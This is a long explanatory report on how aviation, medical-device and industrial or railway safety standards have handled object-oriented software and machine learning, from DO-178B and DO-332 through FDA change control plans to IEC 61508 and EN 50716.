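Rierson published a list of certification concerns in 1999, when few airborne systems used object-oriented software. Rierson considered such software compatible with DO-178B but thought some features of C++ might make the standard's objectives impossible to meet. Rierson suggested coding restrictions, including using "new" only at initialisation and avoiding "delete" and multiple inheritance, in which a class has more than one parent. The paper was a personal view and had no official force.

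Specialists disagreed about whether C++ was still worth using under such restrictions. Rierson quoted an online discussion from 1998 in which Peter Fenelon argued that C++ without its unsafe or difficult features was not much more than C. Jim Jaskol replied that the tools and experience built up around C and C++ could make systems safer. Both arguments were reasonable, but neither man seems to have had failure data to settle the question.

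The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators that Rierson chaired, discussed the concerns in two position papers, CAST-4 on object-oriented technology in 2000 and CAST-8 on C++ in 2002. The papers helped regulators in different countries take the same position, but they did not change DO-178B.

*Considering Object Oriented Technology in Aviation Applications*, by Hayhurst and Holloway, reported that each object-oriented project seeking approval still had to prepare issue papers, formal documents that describe a certification problem and the applicant's proposed solution. A manufacturer could not be sure what a regulator would accept until after it had chosen its design.

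Boeing, Honeywell, Goodrich and Rockwell Collins had tried to reduce this risk by drafting joint guidelines. In 2001 the FAA and NASA joined them to extend the work to the whole industry. The project opened a website for comments that September and invited more than 900 people to contribute. It collected 96 separate concerns and held public workshops in April 2002 and March 2003.

At the second workshop, NASA asked for a session on whether to use object-oriented technology at all. Participants produced 51 questions, many of them about evidence. According to Hayhurst and Holloway, some research had found fewer defects in object-oriented programs, but few studies compared the method directly with older ones. One that did found that novices could apply structured methods more easily, and another found that breaking a system down by function was easier to understand. Some participants also doubted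 that the industry needed a handbook, since DO-178B already applied to any method and a handbook for one method might create demand for many more.

The FAA published the handbook in its 2004 fiscal year. AEA, an avionics trade association, explained that more and more developers were using or considering the technology, but it was still unclear how it fitted DO-178B. The handbook said it was neither policy nor an endorsement.

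The handbook gave surprisingly little guidance on memory. In the January 2004 draft, the volume on best practices matched each concern with guidelines. For the concern that allocation might take unpredictable amounts of time and memory, the FAA wrote that the issue was "not specific to OOT" and did not address it. C programs can indeed fragment their heaps too. But the volume for certification reviewers included instructions to ask whether worst-case memory use was predictable, whether the program handled fragmentation deterministically and whether the developer had dealt with leaks. A project whose plans ignored known issues like these would typically need an issue paper. Developers therefore knew which questions to expect, but the handbook gave them no accepted way to answer.

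### The DO-332 supplement

RTCA and EUROCAE began revising DO-178B in 2005. They kept the main document general and put guidance on particular technologies into supplements, which add to or modify the main document's objectives when a developer uses those technologies. The supplement DO-332, published with DO-178C in December 2011, covers object-oriented technology and related techniques. Other supplements cover model-based development and formal methods.

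The group that wrote DO-332 was supposed to correct and expand the handbook. After two years of discord and little progress, Elliott called the group "the problem child". New members then abandoned the handbook and started again from type theory, the mathematical study of the kinds of values a program can handle. The committee approved the main text in October 2009, but Elliott was still reporting attacks on it in late 2010.

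The new approach rested on a principle that the computer scientist Barbara Liskov stated in 1987. If a property holds for every object of a class, it should also hold for every object of its subclasses. AutoSpeedController violates this principle because a positive adjustment no longer guarantees a speed above zero.

DO-332 gives developers three ways to verify that their classes can safely replace one another. They can prove it formally, run all of a parent class's tests on each subclass that may stand in for it, or test every method that each call might reach. Under the second option, AutoSpeedController would fail its parent's test before anyone installed it in an aircraft. The third is the most expensive of the options that Chilenski and colleagues considered, but it doesn't require the classes to obey Liskov's principle.

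DO-332 lists the vulnerabilities of dynamic memory management. The heap may be too small, free memory may be too fragmented, the program may not get memory back fast enough, or an allocation may take too long. The other vulnerabilities involve references, which a program uses to find its objects. The memory manager might hand out space that another object still occupies, or the program might release an object that it still needs. If the memory manager moves an object, part of the program might keep using the old copy. Each of the common memory management techniques avoids some of these problems and leaves others for the developer to handle.

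| Technique | How it works | What it avoids | What the developer still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pool | The program sets aside equal-sized slots and reuses them | Fragmentation and slow allocation | There are enough slots, and the program returns each one at the right time |
| Stack allocation | A routine's objects disappear when the routine ends | Fragmentation, leaks and slow allocation | The stack cannot overflow, and nothing refers to an object that has gone |
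| Manual heap | The program requests and releases blocks of any size | Use of old copies, because blocks stay where they are | Every other vulnerability is under control |
| Garbage collection | A collector finds and reclaims objects that the program can no longer reach | Release of objects still needed, and fragmentation if the collector also compacts the heap | The heap is large enough, and the collector keeps up, moves objects safely and never delays the program too long |

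In the earlier example, a pool of 20 KB slots would have guaranteed space for the flight plan as long as a slot was free. It would also have wasted half of every slot that held a 10 KB object.

Opinion also softened on garbage collection. In 2002, Chilenski and colleagues thought it "probably" unacceptable in safety-critical software, because nobody could predict when the collector would run, how long it would take or where it would leave the data. By 2011, Elliott could list four real-time collectors for Java, designed to work within time limits. A developer who uses one has to show that it frees memory before the program runs out. For instance, if a program consumes 2 MB a second and has 10 MB to spare, the collector must finish each round within five seconds. Elliott still called the technique somewhat controversial, and complained that people often dismissed it as "too complicated" without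 any agreed measure of complexity.

### Use since 2011

European regulators quickly replaced their own guidance on object-oriented software with the supplement, DO-332. A section of a memorandum that EASA proposed in February 2011 had listed 17 items for object-oriented projects to address, including a demonstration of worst-case memory use and processor load. In *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), EASA dropped that section because DO-332 covered the subject. It kept separate guidance on stack overflows, which it thought DO-178C and its supplements did not cover well enough.

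It is hard to tell how many developers have used DO-332, because neither the FAA nor EASA appears to publish figures. Some object-oriented projects may not need it, since EASA lets companies keep using processes they developed under DO-178B if it has already evaluated and accepted their object-oriented methods. *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, by the programming-tool supplier AdaCore, treats projects that avoid object-oriented features as a separate case, which suggests that many still do. There also seems to be no public comparison of failure rates between object-oriented and conventional flight software, so DO-332's effect on safety is unknown. Other industries were slower to produce similar guidance, and the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) has only recently proposed methods for object-oriented software in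 industrial equipment.

A dispute over level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, does show that developers were working through the details. DO-178C does not apply its main checks on memory management at this level, but one of DO-332's level D design activities is that a "strategy for memory management should be developed". Critics objected that this required object-oriented projects to do work that conventional ones could skip.

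The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2020), a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, defended the requirement in a discussion paper. It said that conventional programs typically use fixed-size pools or allocate all their memory at start-up and then turn allocation off. Object-oriented programs create and discard objects as they run, so a poor choice of memory scheme can stop even a level D program from doing its job. The group concluded that developers must describe the scheme at level D, but don't have to demonstrate that it is robust unless the software is level C or above. The group's opinion isn't official policy, but under its interpretation the extra work at level D is fairly small.

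## Medical devices: fixed algorithms and pre-approved changes, 1995 to 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a medical device built around a neural network in 1995, when aviation specialists had not yet agreed on how to certify object-oriented programs. Neither the FDA nor the European Union seems ever to have banned machine learning from medical devices. But a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device must submit it for another review. This rule kept one kind of machine learning off the market, because it made selling a device that kept changing itself impractical.

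### PAPNET

The 1995 device, PAPNET, helped laboratories check cervical smears. A technician examines each smear under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones, and missing them can leave a cancer untreated. *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, by Koss, Sherman and colleagues, described PAPNET as an interactive instrument. Its neural network selected and enlarged the 128 most abnormal-looking cells, and a person decided what they were. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, laboratories would send every smear they had judged normal to a centre run by the manufacturer, Neuromedical Systems, which would recheck it for about $20.

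The FDA was ready for products of this kind. Its *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), dated two months before Neuromedical applied, set out the information the agency wanted from manufacturers. The FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) records that the agency considered an expert panel's recommendation and approved PAPNET less than 14 months after receiving the application.

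In one test, PAPNET caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97%. In another, the company re-examined earlier smears from 228 women with cervical cancer and found that laboratories had misread those of 72. It probably helped that PAPNET only rechecked smears a laboratory had already passed. If the network missed an abnormal cell, the patient was usually no worse off than without PAPNET.

It is less clear whether the second look was worth the money. The FDA later let the company advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed smears as rechecking the same number by hand, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. But JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998) summarised a study by O'Leary and colleagues, which found that PAPNET was only slightly more accurate than traditional methods and cost 20 to 30 times as much. Both claims can be true, because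 missed smears are rare. If rechecking 10,000 normal smears by hand would turn up two mistakes, PAPNET would find about 14, at a cost of $200,000, or roughly $14,000 per mistake.

### IDx-DR

The FDA went much further in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist to interpret the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether they need to see an eye specialist.

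In the trial behind the decision, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. They compared the software's results with those of experts at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, who graded each patient's disease by a standard protocol. The software produced a usable result for 96% of patients. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, reported in *Pivotal Trial Results Behind the FDA's First Ever Clearance* that the system exceeded all the targets set before the trial.

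The main analysis covered 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198, a sensitivity of 87% (95% confidence interval, 82% to 92%). It correctly cleared 90% of the other participants, which is its specificity. Because they were the majority, there were still about 64 false alarms, so a positive result was right about 73% of the time.

A flight control computer that gave a wrong answer in 13% of dangerous situations would not be approved. In screening, however, the patient might otherwise not be examined at all, and a false alarm usually leads only to an extra appointment. Medical regulators can therefore weigh an error rate against a benefit, and a trial can measure error rates of this size with a few hundred patients. Developers of diagnostic devices thus avoid the problem that Butler and Finelli described for aircraft, where no practical test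 is long enough to measure the failure rate. However, the trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not show whether fewer patients lost their sight.

### The rule about changes

A medical device usually reaches the American market by one of three routes. Under a 510(k) submission, the FDA "clears" a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route, which IDx-DR took, is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), the route PAPNET took.

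Federal regulations require the manufacturer of a cleared device to submit a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change to its intended use. The manufacturer of a device with premarket approval generally needs a supplement for any change affecting safety or effectiveness. These regulations apply equally to new batteries, new alloys and neural networks.

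Rules on software changes are awkward for a model that learns in service, even when the learning works. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, explains that a software change may need review if it significantly affects clinical performance. That includes improvements, so a retrained model may need review even if it detects many more tumours than before.

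Manufacturers got round this by freezing their models before sale. The FDA noted in 2019 that the AI software it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which it defined as giving the same result for the same input and not changing with use. Manufacturers could still collect data, retrain the model in their own laboratories and submit the new version for review.

A frozen model can become less accurate after approval as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. The rule discouraged manufacturers from correcting this quickly.

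The FDA can ban devices, but the test is the harm a device does to patients, whatever technique its designers used. Section 516 of the federal drug and device law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets the agency ban a device, or a particular use of one, that presents "substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If better labelling could remove the problem, the manufacturer gets a chance to change the labels first.

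### From a discussion paper to a statute

In the 2019 paper, the FDA proposed reviewing future changes in advance. A manufacturer would prepare two documents. The SaMD (software as a medical device) Pre-Specifications would describe the changes the manufacturer expected to make, and the Algorithm Change Protocol would explain how it would make and test each one. The Pre-Specifications would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device. If an update stayed inside that region and followed the protocol, the manufacturer could release it and would only need to keep a record.

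The agency had already tried something similar with genetic sequencing tests, but it acknowledged that it might need new legal powers to apply the whole scheme. It also distinguished learning from updating. An algorithm learns when new data change the version in the laboratory or on a server, and it is updated only when the manufacturer puts that version into use. An algorithm can therefore learn continually while the manufacturer releases only versions that have passed a test.

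Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. The section covers all devices, with or without AI. If a change is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP), the manufacturer does not need a supplement or a new 510(k). The FDA may set labelling and performance requirements and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

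Congress also included two safeguards. The FDA can authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot sell a poor model on the promise that it will improve. A competitor seeking to show equivalence must compare its product with the original version of the device, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates the FDA had never individually examined could become the benchmark for other companies' products. An updated version can serve as the comparison device, or predicate, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

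The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance only makes recommendations, but a plan is binding once the FDA has authorised it. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seize the product or seek an injunction.

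### What a change plan contains

A plan has three parts. The first, the Description of Modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and how it expects the device to perform afterwards. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can verify and validate. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether every device will get the same update, and whether a person or the software will carry it out.

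For each change, the Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks, and release the update to users. The third part, the Impact Assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the protocol's tests will control the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care. Software monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and triggers the alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original device's.

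The agency leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original model detects 90% of episodes and the agreed margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer has to show with 95% confidence that the new model detects at least 88%. It retrains the model and tests it on 2,000 episodes that the developers have never seen. The new model detects 1,796 of them, or 89.8%, and gives significantly fewer false alarms. If p is the measured sensitivity and n the number of episodes, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

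p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.898 − 1.96 × √(0.898 × 0.102/2,000) ≈ 0.885.

This is above 88%, so the update passes. The manufacturer changes the labelling, tells the hospitals and files the results, without sending the FDA a new submission. If the manufacturer had tested only 200 episodes and detected 180, the measured sensitivity would have been slightly higher, at 90%, but the lower limit would have been about 86% and the update would have failed.

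Suppose the retrained model can detect instability before it begins (15 minutes before, in the 2019 version of this example), and the manufacturer wants to advertise the device as a predictor. Predictions could be very useful to nurses, but the plan contains no method for testing them, and the new claim could significantly affect safety. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission, even though it followed the agreed procedure for retraining.

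| Device | Change after authorisation | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the agreed margin | No |
| Intensive care alarm | New claim to predict instability | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | No |
| Skin lesion software | Images from a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention | Yes |
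| Skin lesion software | New version for patients, where the original was for healthcare providers | Yes |

The FDA's alarm example compares every update with the original device. If each update instead only had to come within two percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing the test.

Repeated testing causes a subtler problem. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time and a manufacturer tests 20 bad models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers who reuse the same test data can also learn its peculiarities and tune the model to them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep test data away from developers and what they will do if they plan to reuse it. It doesn't prescribe a single answer, so whether a plan is accepted depends a good deal on the reviewer.

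The final scheme is narrower than the one the FDA proposed in a 2019 paper. One example in that paper was software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. Once the software became accurate enough, its manufacturer could have let it alert nurses too, even though this would have changed its intended use. The 2022 statute and the final guidance require planned changes to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the medical conditions or patients a device is for would be too hard to judge in advance.

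The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, for devices that adapt separately to each hospital, and for continuous updates. It suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what automatic updates can change. A continually learning device is therefore lawful in the United States if its manufacturer can specify the learning and the tests beforehand. If a manufacturer cannot resolve problems with its plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

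### Notified bodies in Europe

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Governments designate and supervise these bodies, but the bodies decide whether to issue the certificates manufacturers need. Their shared opinions can therefore keep a product off the market without any change in the law.

The German notified bodies once took a position close to a ban on AI that continues to learn in the field. *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023) quotes the bodies' questionnaire on AI, which described such AI as "not certifiable in principle" and static AI as certifiable in principle. The bodies reasoned that a manufacturer has to verify and validate a definite version of a product, which a model that keeps learning doesn't have.

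European law supported this view but did not quite require it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and a notified body must approve changes that could affect a device's safety or performance. Guidance from 2014, written under the previous law, counted an algorithm change that affects diagnosis or therapy as substantial. A diagnostic model that learned from every patient would presumably make such changes constantly.

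Prinz and colleagues, writing for the German engineering association VDE, argued that the regulation leaves room for something like the American plan. If "repeatable" meant that software could never change, even a security patch would break the rule, so they took it to mean that the software must behave consistently between one change and the next. They also argued that if a notified body had already assessed a planned change, assessing it again would add nothing to patient safety.

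Their example was software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a radiologist. During its first six months in use, the model would also learn from images made by a second manufacturer's scanner. The plan would specify acceptable image quality, require radiologists to review the new images, and include an alarm in case the model's performance fell. Prinz and colleagues have a good argument about the purpose of the law, but a manufacturer could not compel a notified body to accept their recommendation.

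The notified bodies softened their position in November 2024, when their European association, Team-NB, and its German counterpart published the questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). In it, they say that they do not currently consider self-learning devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep operation within the validated scope. They decide case by case, and a change that exceeds a certain threshold may still require a new assessment. The questionnaire is not mandatory, but manufacturers have good reason to consult it because the bodies that assess their devices helped write it.

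The remaining difference between Europe and America is mostly procedural. A US statute entitles a company to make the changes in an authorised plan, while a European company under the Medical Device Regulation depends more on its notified body's judgement. The EU's AI Act may narrow this difference, though the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Prinz and colleagues noted that, under the Commission's draft, changes a provider had determined in advance and documented at the first assessment would not count as substantial modifications.

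### What IEC 62304 requires

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. The 2006 standard, as amended in 2015, has three safety classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to serious injury or death. Manufacturers must plan the work, write requirements, test against them, control versions and manage maintenance, and these obligations are more detailed in the higher classes.

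IEC 62304 has no counterpart to the graded tables of techniques in IEC 61508, and it does not mention machine learning. It does not prohibit neural networks in class C software, but it also gives no guidance on how much training data is enough, how to judge whether the data represent the patients, or what level of accuracy would justify release.

Assessors fill the gap with other documents, as the notified bodies' questionnaire shows. Team-NB cites clauses of EN 62304, the European edition, for general matters such as development planning, software requirements and the life cycle after release. For bias and unrepresentative data, it relies mostly on the Medical Device Regulation and on ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In places it also borrows from AI documents not written for medicine, and it warns that these apply only to a limited extent.

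Some of its questions would be hard for any developer to answer with confidence, such as whether the manufacturer has compared AI with alternative methods and shown that the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risk. A company whose neural network is only slightly better than a simple formula might struggle to justify the less transparent method. This question is about the closest European assessors come to advising against ML in general.

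### How many devices, and how good is the evidence?

The FDA (2025) counted more than 1,250 authorised AI-enabled devices on the American market. The number with change plans is less clear. By December 2024 the agency had authorised plans through all three review routes, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, but the AI devices then on the market were still locked. The early plans seem mainly to have made it easier to replace one locked model with another.

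The IDx-DR trial was unusually thorough, and the number of authorised devices does not show how much evidence supports them. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the manufacturers had reported only retrospective studies, which test software on existing data. The summaries for 93 included no evaluation at more than one site. A model that does well on stored images from one hospital can do badly at another with different scanners and patients. Some companies may have had better data that the public summaries left out.

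Recalls give a rough indication of what happened after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The reason for a recall can be anything from a minor software correction to a serious hazard, and the neural network isn't necessarily at fault. Still, more testing before sale might often have found the faults that surface so soon.

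These problems arose almost entirely in devices with frozen models. Freezing a model showed exactly which version the FDA had reviewed, but it could not make up for a weak test of that version. A change plan likewise cannot make up for weak data or pass marks.

### Rules in late 2026 and generative models

American and European requirements for manufacturers have moved closer together. In February 2026, a new FDA rule replaced most of the agency's requirements for quality systems with those of the international standard ISO 13485. Quality systems are the procedures a company uses to control design and production. European notified bodies rely on the same standard throughout their AI questionnaire, so a company that documents its retraining process for one regulator can reuse much of the work for the other.

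The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) sets out the agency's wider expectations for AI devices, from design to use. It includes an example "model card", a short public summary of how a model works and performs. In Europe, manufacturers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. After a pilot project, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, wrote *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), which shows where the two sets of requirements overlap.

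Generative models, which produce text or images and can respond to almost any request, are harder to fit into either system. The FDA devoted the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee to them in November 2024. The transcript, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), shows that the agenda covered the whole life of a product. The agency has not excluded generative models from change plans. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of a conference session, the FDA is open to reviewing modifications based on generative AI.

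A plan for such a device would still have to meet the same conditions. IDx-DR checks for one disease, so 819 patients were enough to estimate how often it is wrong. A chatbot that advises on symptoms could get thousands of different questions, and retraining might improve its answers to most of them but make its answers dangerous on a few that nobody thought to test. Many companies also build their products on a general model that another company owns and updates. To promise the FDA that every change would follow the plan, the manufacturer would need to keep using a fixed version of that model or learn of each update early enough to test it.

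## Industrial and railway standards that advise against AI, 1998 to 2026

The medical software standard IEC 62304 doesn't mention machine learning, but IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has graded artificial intelligence since its first edition in 1998. The entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", is in the table of techniques for software architecture, the overall structure of a program. The IEC makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and grades it as not recommended (NR) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Some engineers read this as a judgement on neural networks, but the IEC probably didn't intend it as one.

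### What the IEC meant by artificial intelligence

The IEC describes the technique in surprisingly favorable terms in clause C.3.9 of a companion volume, IEC 61508-7. It writes that AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system" (quoted in Braband and Schäbe, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Diverse channels do the same job by different means. The IEC reasons that developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it.

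The clause seems to describe an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, such as "if the pump's pressure falls while its motor current rises, suspect a blockage". A reviewer can check every rule, but a neural network has no such rules, so the clause is little help to anyone who wants to use one.

The NR grade also seems to cover only some uses of AI. Jens Braband of the rail supplier Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, which assesses safety systems, point out that the next line of the table is dynamic reconfiguration, and that both entries are about how a control system responds to its own faults. A system that used AI to repair itself would become unpredictable just after something had gone wrong. In their view, this objection doesn't apply to AI that does the system's ordinary work, such as spotting obstacles.

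Their reading fits the wording, but an assessor may not share it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, takes the NR grade to cover AI generally and gives complexity as one of the main objections. An assessor who agrees will expect a developer to justify a neural network at SIL 2 like any other NR technique.

Winning the argument about the wording wouldn't get the network approved either, because IEC 61508 expects developers to prevent software failures by careful work. It treats these failures as systematic, meaning a faulty program fails whenever the same conditions recur. But a trained network makes some mistakes however carefully its developers work, so Braband and Schäbe suggest treating these mistakes like random hardware failures and counting them against the same limit on dangerous failures. If a SIL 2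 function may fail dangerously once in a million hours, the designer might allot 40% of that limit to the hardware and 60% to the network.

The designer then has to know the network's error rate, which is hard even in a simple case. Braband and Schäbe use the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. If left objects measure 0 on average and right objects 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the dividing line is at 5, the classifier will get about 3 objects in 10 million wrong. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, it will get about 27 wrong. A developer who estimated the standard deviation from 50 examples could easily make an error of that size. These figures also assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which Braband and Schäbe say a real project would have to justify.

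The alternative is to rely on experience in service, but for SIL 4 they put the minimum at 300 million hours without a failure, which they acknowledge is hard to accumulate. They conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself, and that this gets harder as the model becomes more flexible.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

In January 2024, ISO and the IEC published *Artificial intelligence*, a technical report usually known as TR 5469, which describes the risks of using AI in safety functions and possible ways to control them. It contains no requirements, although Ladkin warns that courts may treat such a document as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. TR 5469 says that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, but doesn't name them there. That description doesn't fit IEC 61508, where NR is not a ban.

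TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level depends on what the AI does and how directly it could affect safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and automated decisions are possible | A camera system that brakes a train |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but automated decisions are not possible | Diagnostics that report a failing sensor |
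| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes braking logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot | A tool that writes a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Passenger information software in a sealed-off part of the computer |

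The technology class depends on how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. A model of how a bearing heats up under load might qualify, because engineers can compare it with well-understood physics. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the AI the properties it needs. They cannot identify such methods for Class III. A developer can use even a very opaque network at level D, but the class matters a great deal at level A1.

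In TR 5469, an AI system typically has a model, which holds the learned knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to work out an answer. ISO and the IEC expect that existing safety methods can often deal with the algorithm. Ladkin's main criticism is that this division doesn't fit adaptive control, where a neural network adjusts a machine's controls while the machine operates, as in a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s. The part of that system that commands the aircraft contains the learned network, so it cannot be the simple algorithm that ISO and the IEC describe.

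Ladkin is right about such controllers, but his objection matters less for a frozen network that classifies images, because it fits the description reasonably well. He also complained that TR 5469 does not define "model". The published version defines "AI model" as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, but this is so broad that it hardly answers his complaint.

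ISO and the IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can set requirements for developers who claim to follow it.

### The railway table names machine learning

Railways want machine learning partly so that trains can drive themselves on ordinary lines. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that these metros depend on trackside equipment that communicates with the train. On a line without it, a driverless train has to read signals designed for human eyes, and a camera with a neural network is the obvious way to do this.

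The railway software standard EN 50128 mentioned AI in an annex but did not discuss how such software learns. In 2023 CENELEC published its replacement, EN 50716, which also covers software on board trains. Line 13 of its Table A.3, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", isn't limited to fault correction, so a railway supplier cannot argue, as Braband and Schäbe did about IEC 61508, that it only concerns systems that repair themselves. CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against AI in software at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but is more restrictive about software that has to meet a SIL.

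EN 50716 has more legal weight than most standards. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/424* (2025) added it to the EU's list of harmonised railway standards, so a product that follows it is presumed to meet certain EU signalling requirements. Suppliers that depart from the standard have to prove compliance in some other way.

### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to EN 50716 that deals entirely with AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, an online listing that reproduces much of the draft, shows that the committee wanted to clear up misunderstandings without changing the standard's requirements or recommendations. In BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British standards body's copy of the original proposal, the committee explained that railways had no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying and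 validating AI, which made it hard to justify "less restrictive provisions".

This is a sensible reason for caution, but it could keep the table unchanged for a long time, because the committee is waiting for accepted methods and suppliers have less reason to fund their development while the table discourages the use of AI. The committee did hope that clearer guidance would encourage developers to explore AI where it is safe.

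The draft's most useful clarification is that Table A.3 does not directly apply to support tools or to the writing of source code and application data. The table covers only the architecture of functions that run in service. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft code or test cases for a SIL 4 interlocking without going against the table's entry on AI. The code would still have to pass all the checks that EN 50716 requires at SIL 4, and the standard's separate rules for tools would apply.

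The supplier of a cloud-based tool may also change the model behind it at any time, so an engineer investigating a fault ten years later might be unable to reproduce how the tool generated a piece of code. The draft advises developers to record the versions of any changing models and data and to consider keeping local copies in case the supplier discontinues the tool.

The committee is much less encouraging about AI in the running system. It lists four challenges and writes that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development.

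One task is to make sure the training data are complete and accurate enough. Without a full specification, developers cannot easily check whether the data leave something out. The data must cover enough cases that the system is sufficiently unlikely to encounter a situation they don't represent.

The committee also objects that trained software is hard to verify, because engineers cannot tell how much of a network's behaviour their tests have covered and cannot make up for this by analysing its structure. The usual measures of coverage do not help. A single image can execute almost every line of a typical network's program, so tests can reach nearly full statement coverage without showing much about how the network will treat the next image.

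ML is attractive because a network can generalise to cases that nobody defined beforehand, but this also makes validation difficult. An engineer has to establish that the network has learned the right function and not one that merely agrees with it on the examples. The committee's last challenge covers adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to produce a wrong answer, and what the committee calls "missing causality". For example, if most of the red signals in the training photographs had snow around them, a network might learn to detect snow instead.

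CENELEC's enquiry on the draft closed on 26 June 2026. Serbia's standards body had closed its vote three weeks earlier, according to ISS's *Railway Applications* (2025). CENELEC doesn't appear to have announced the result, and iTeh Standards gives April 2027 as the publication date. Approval would not change the grades.

### A legal route around the table

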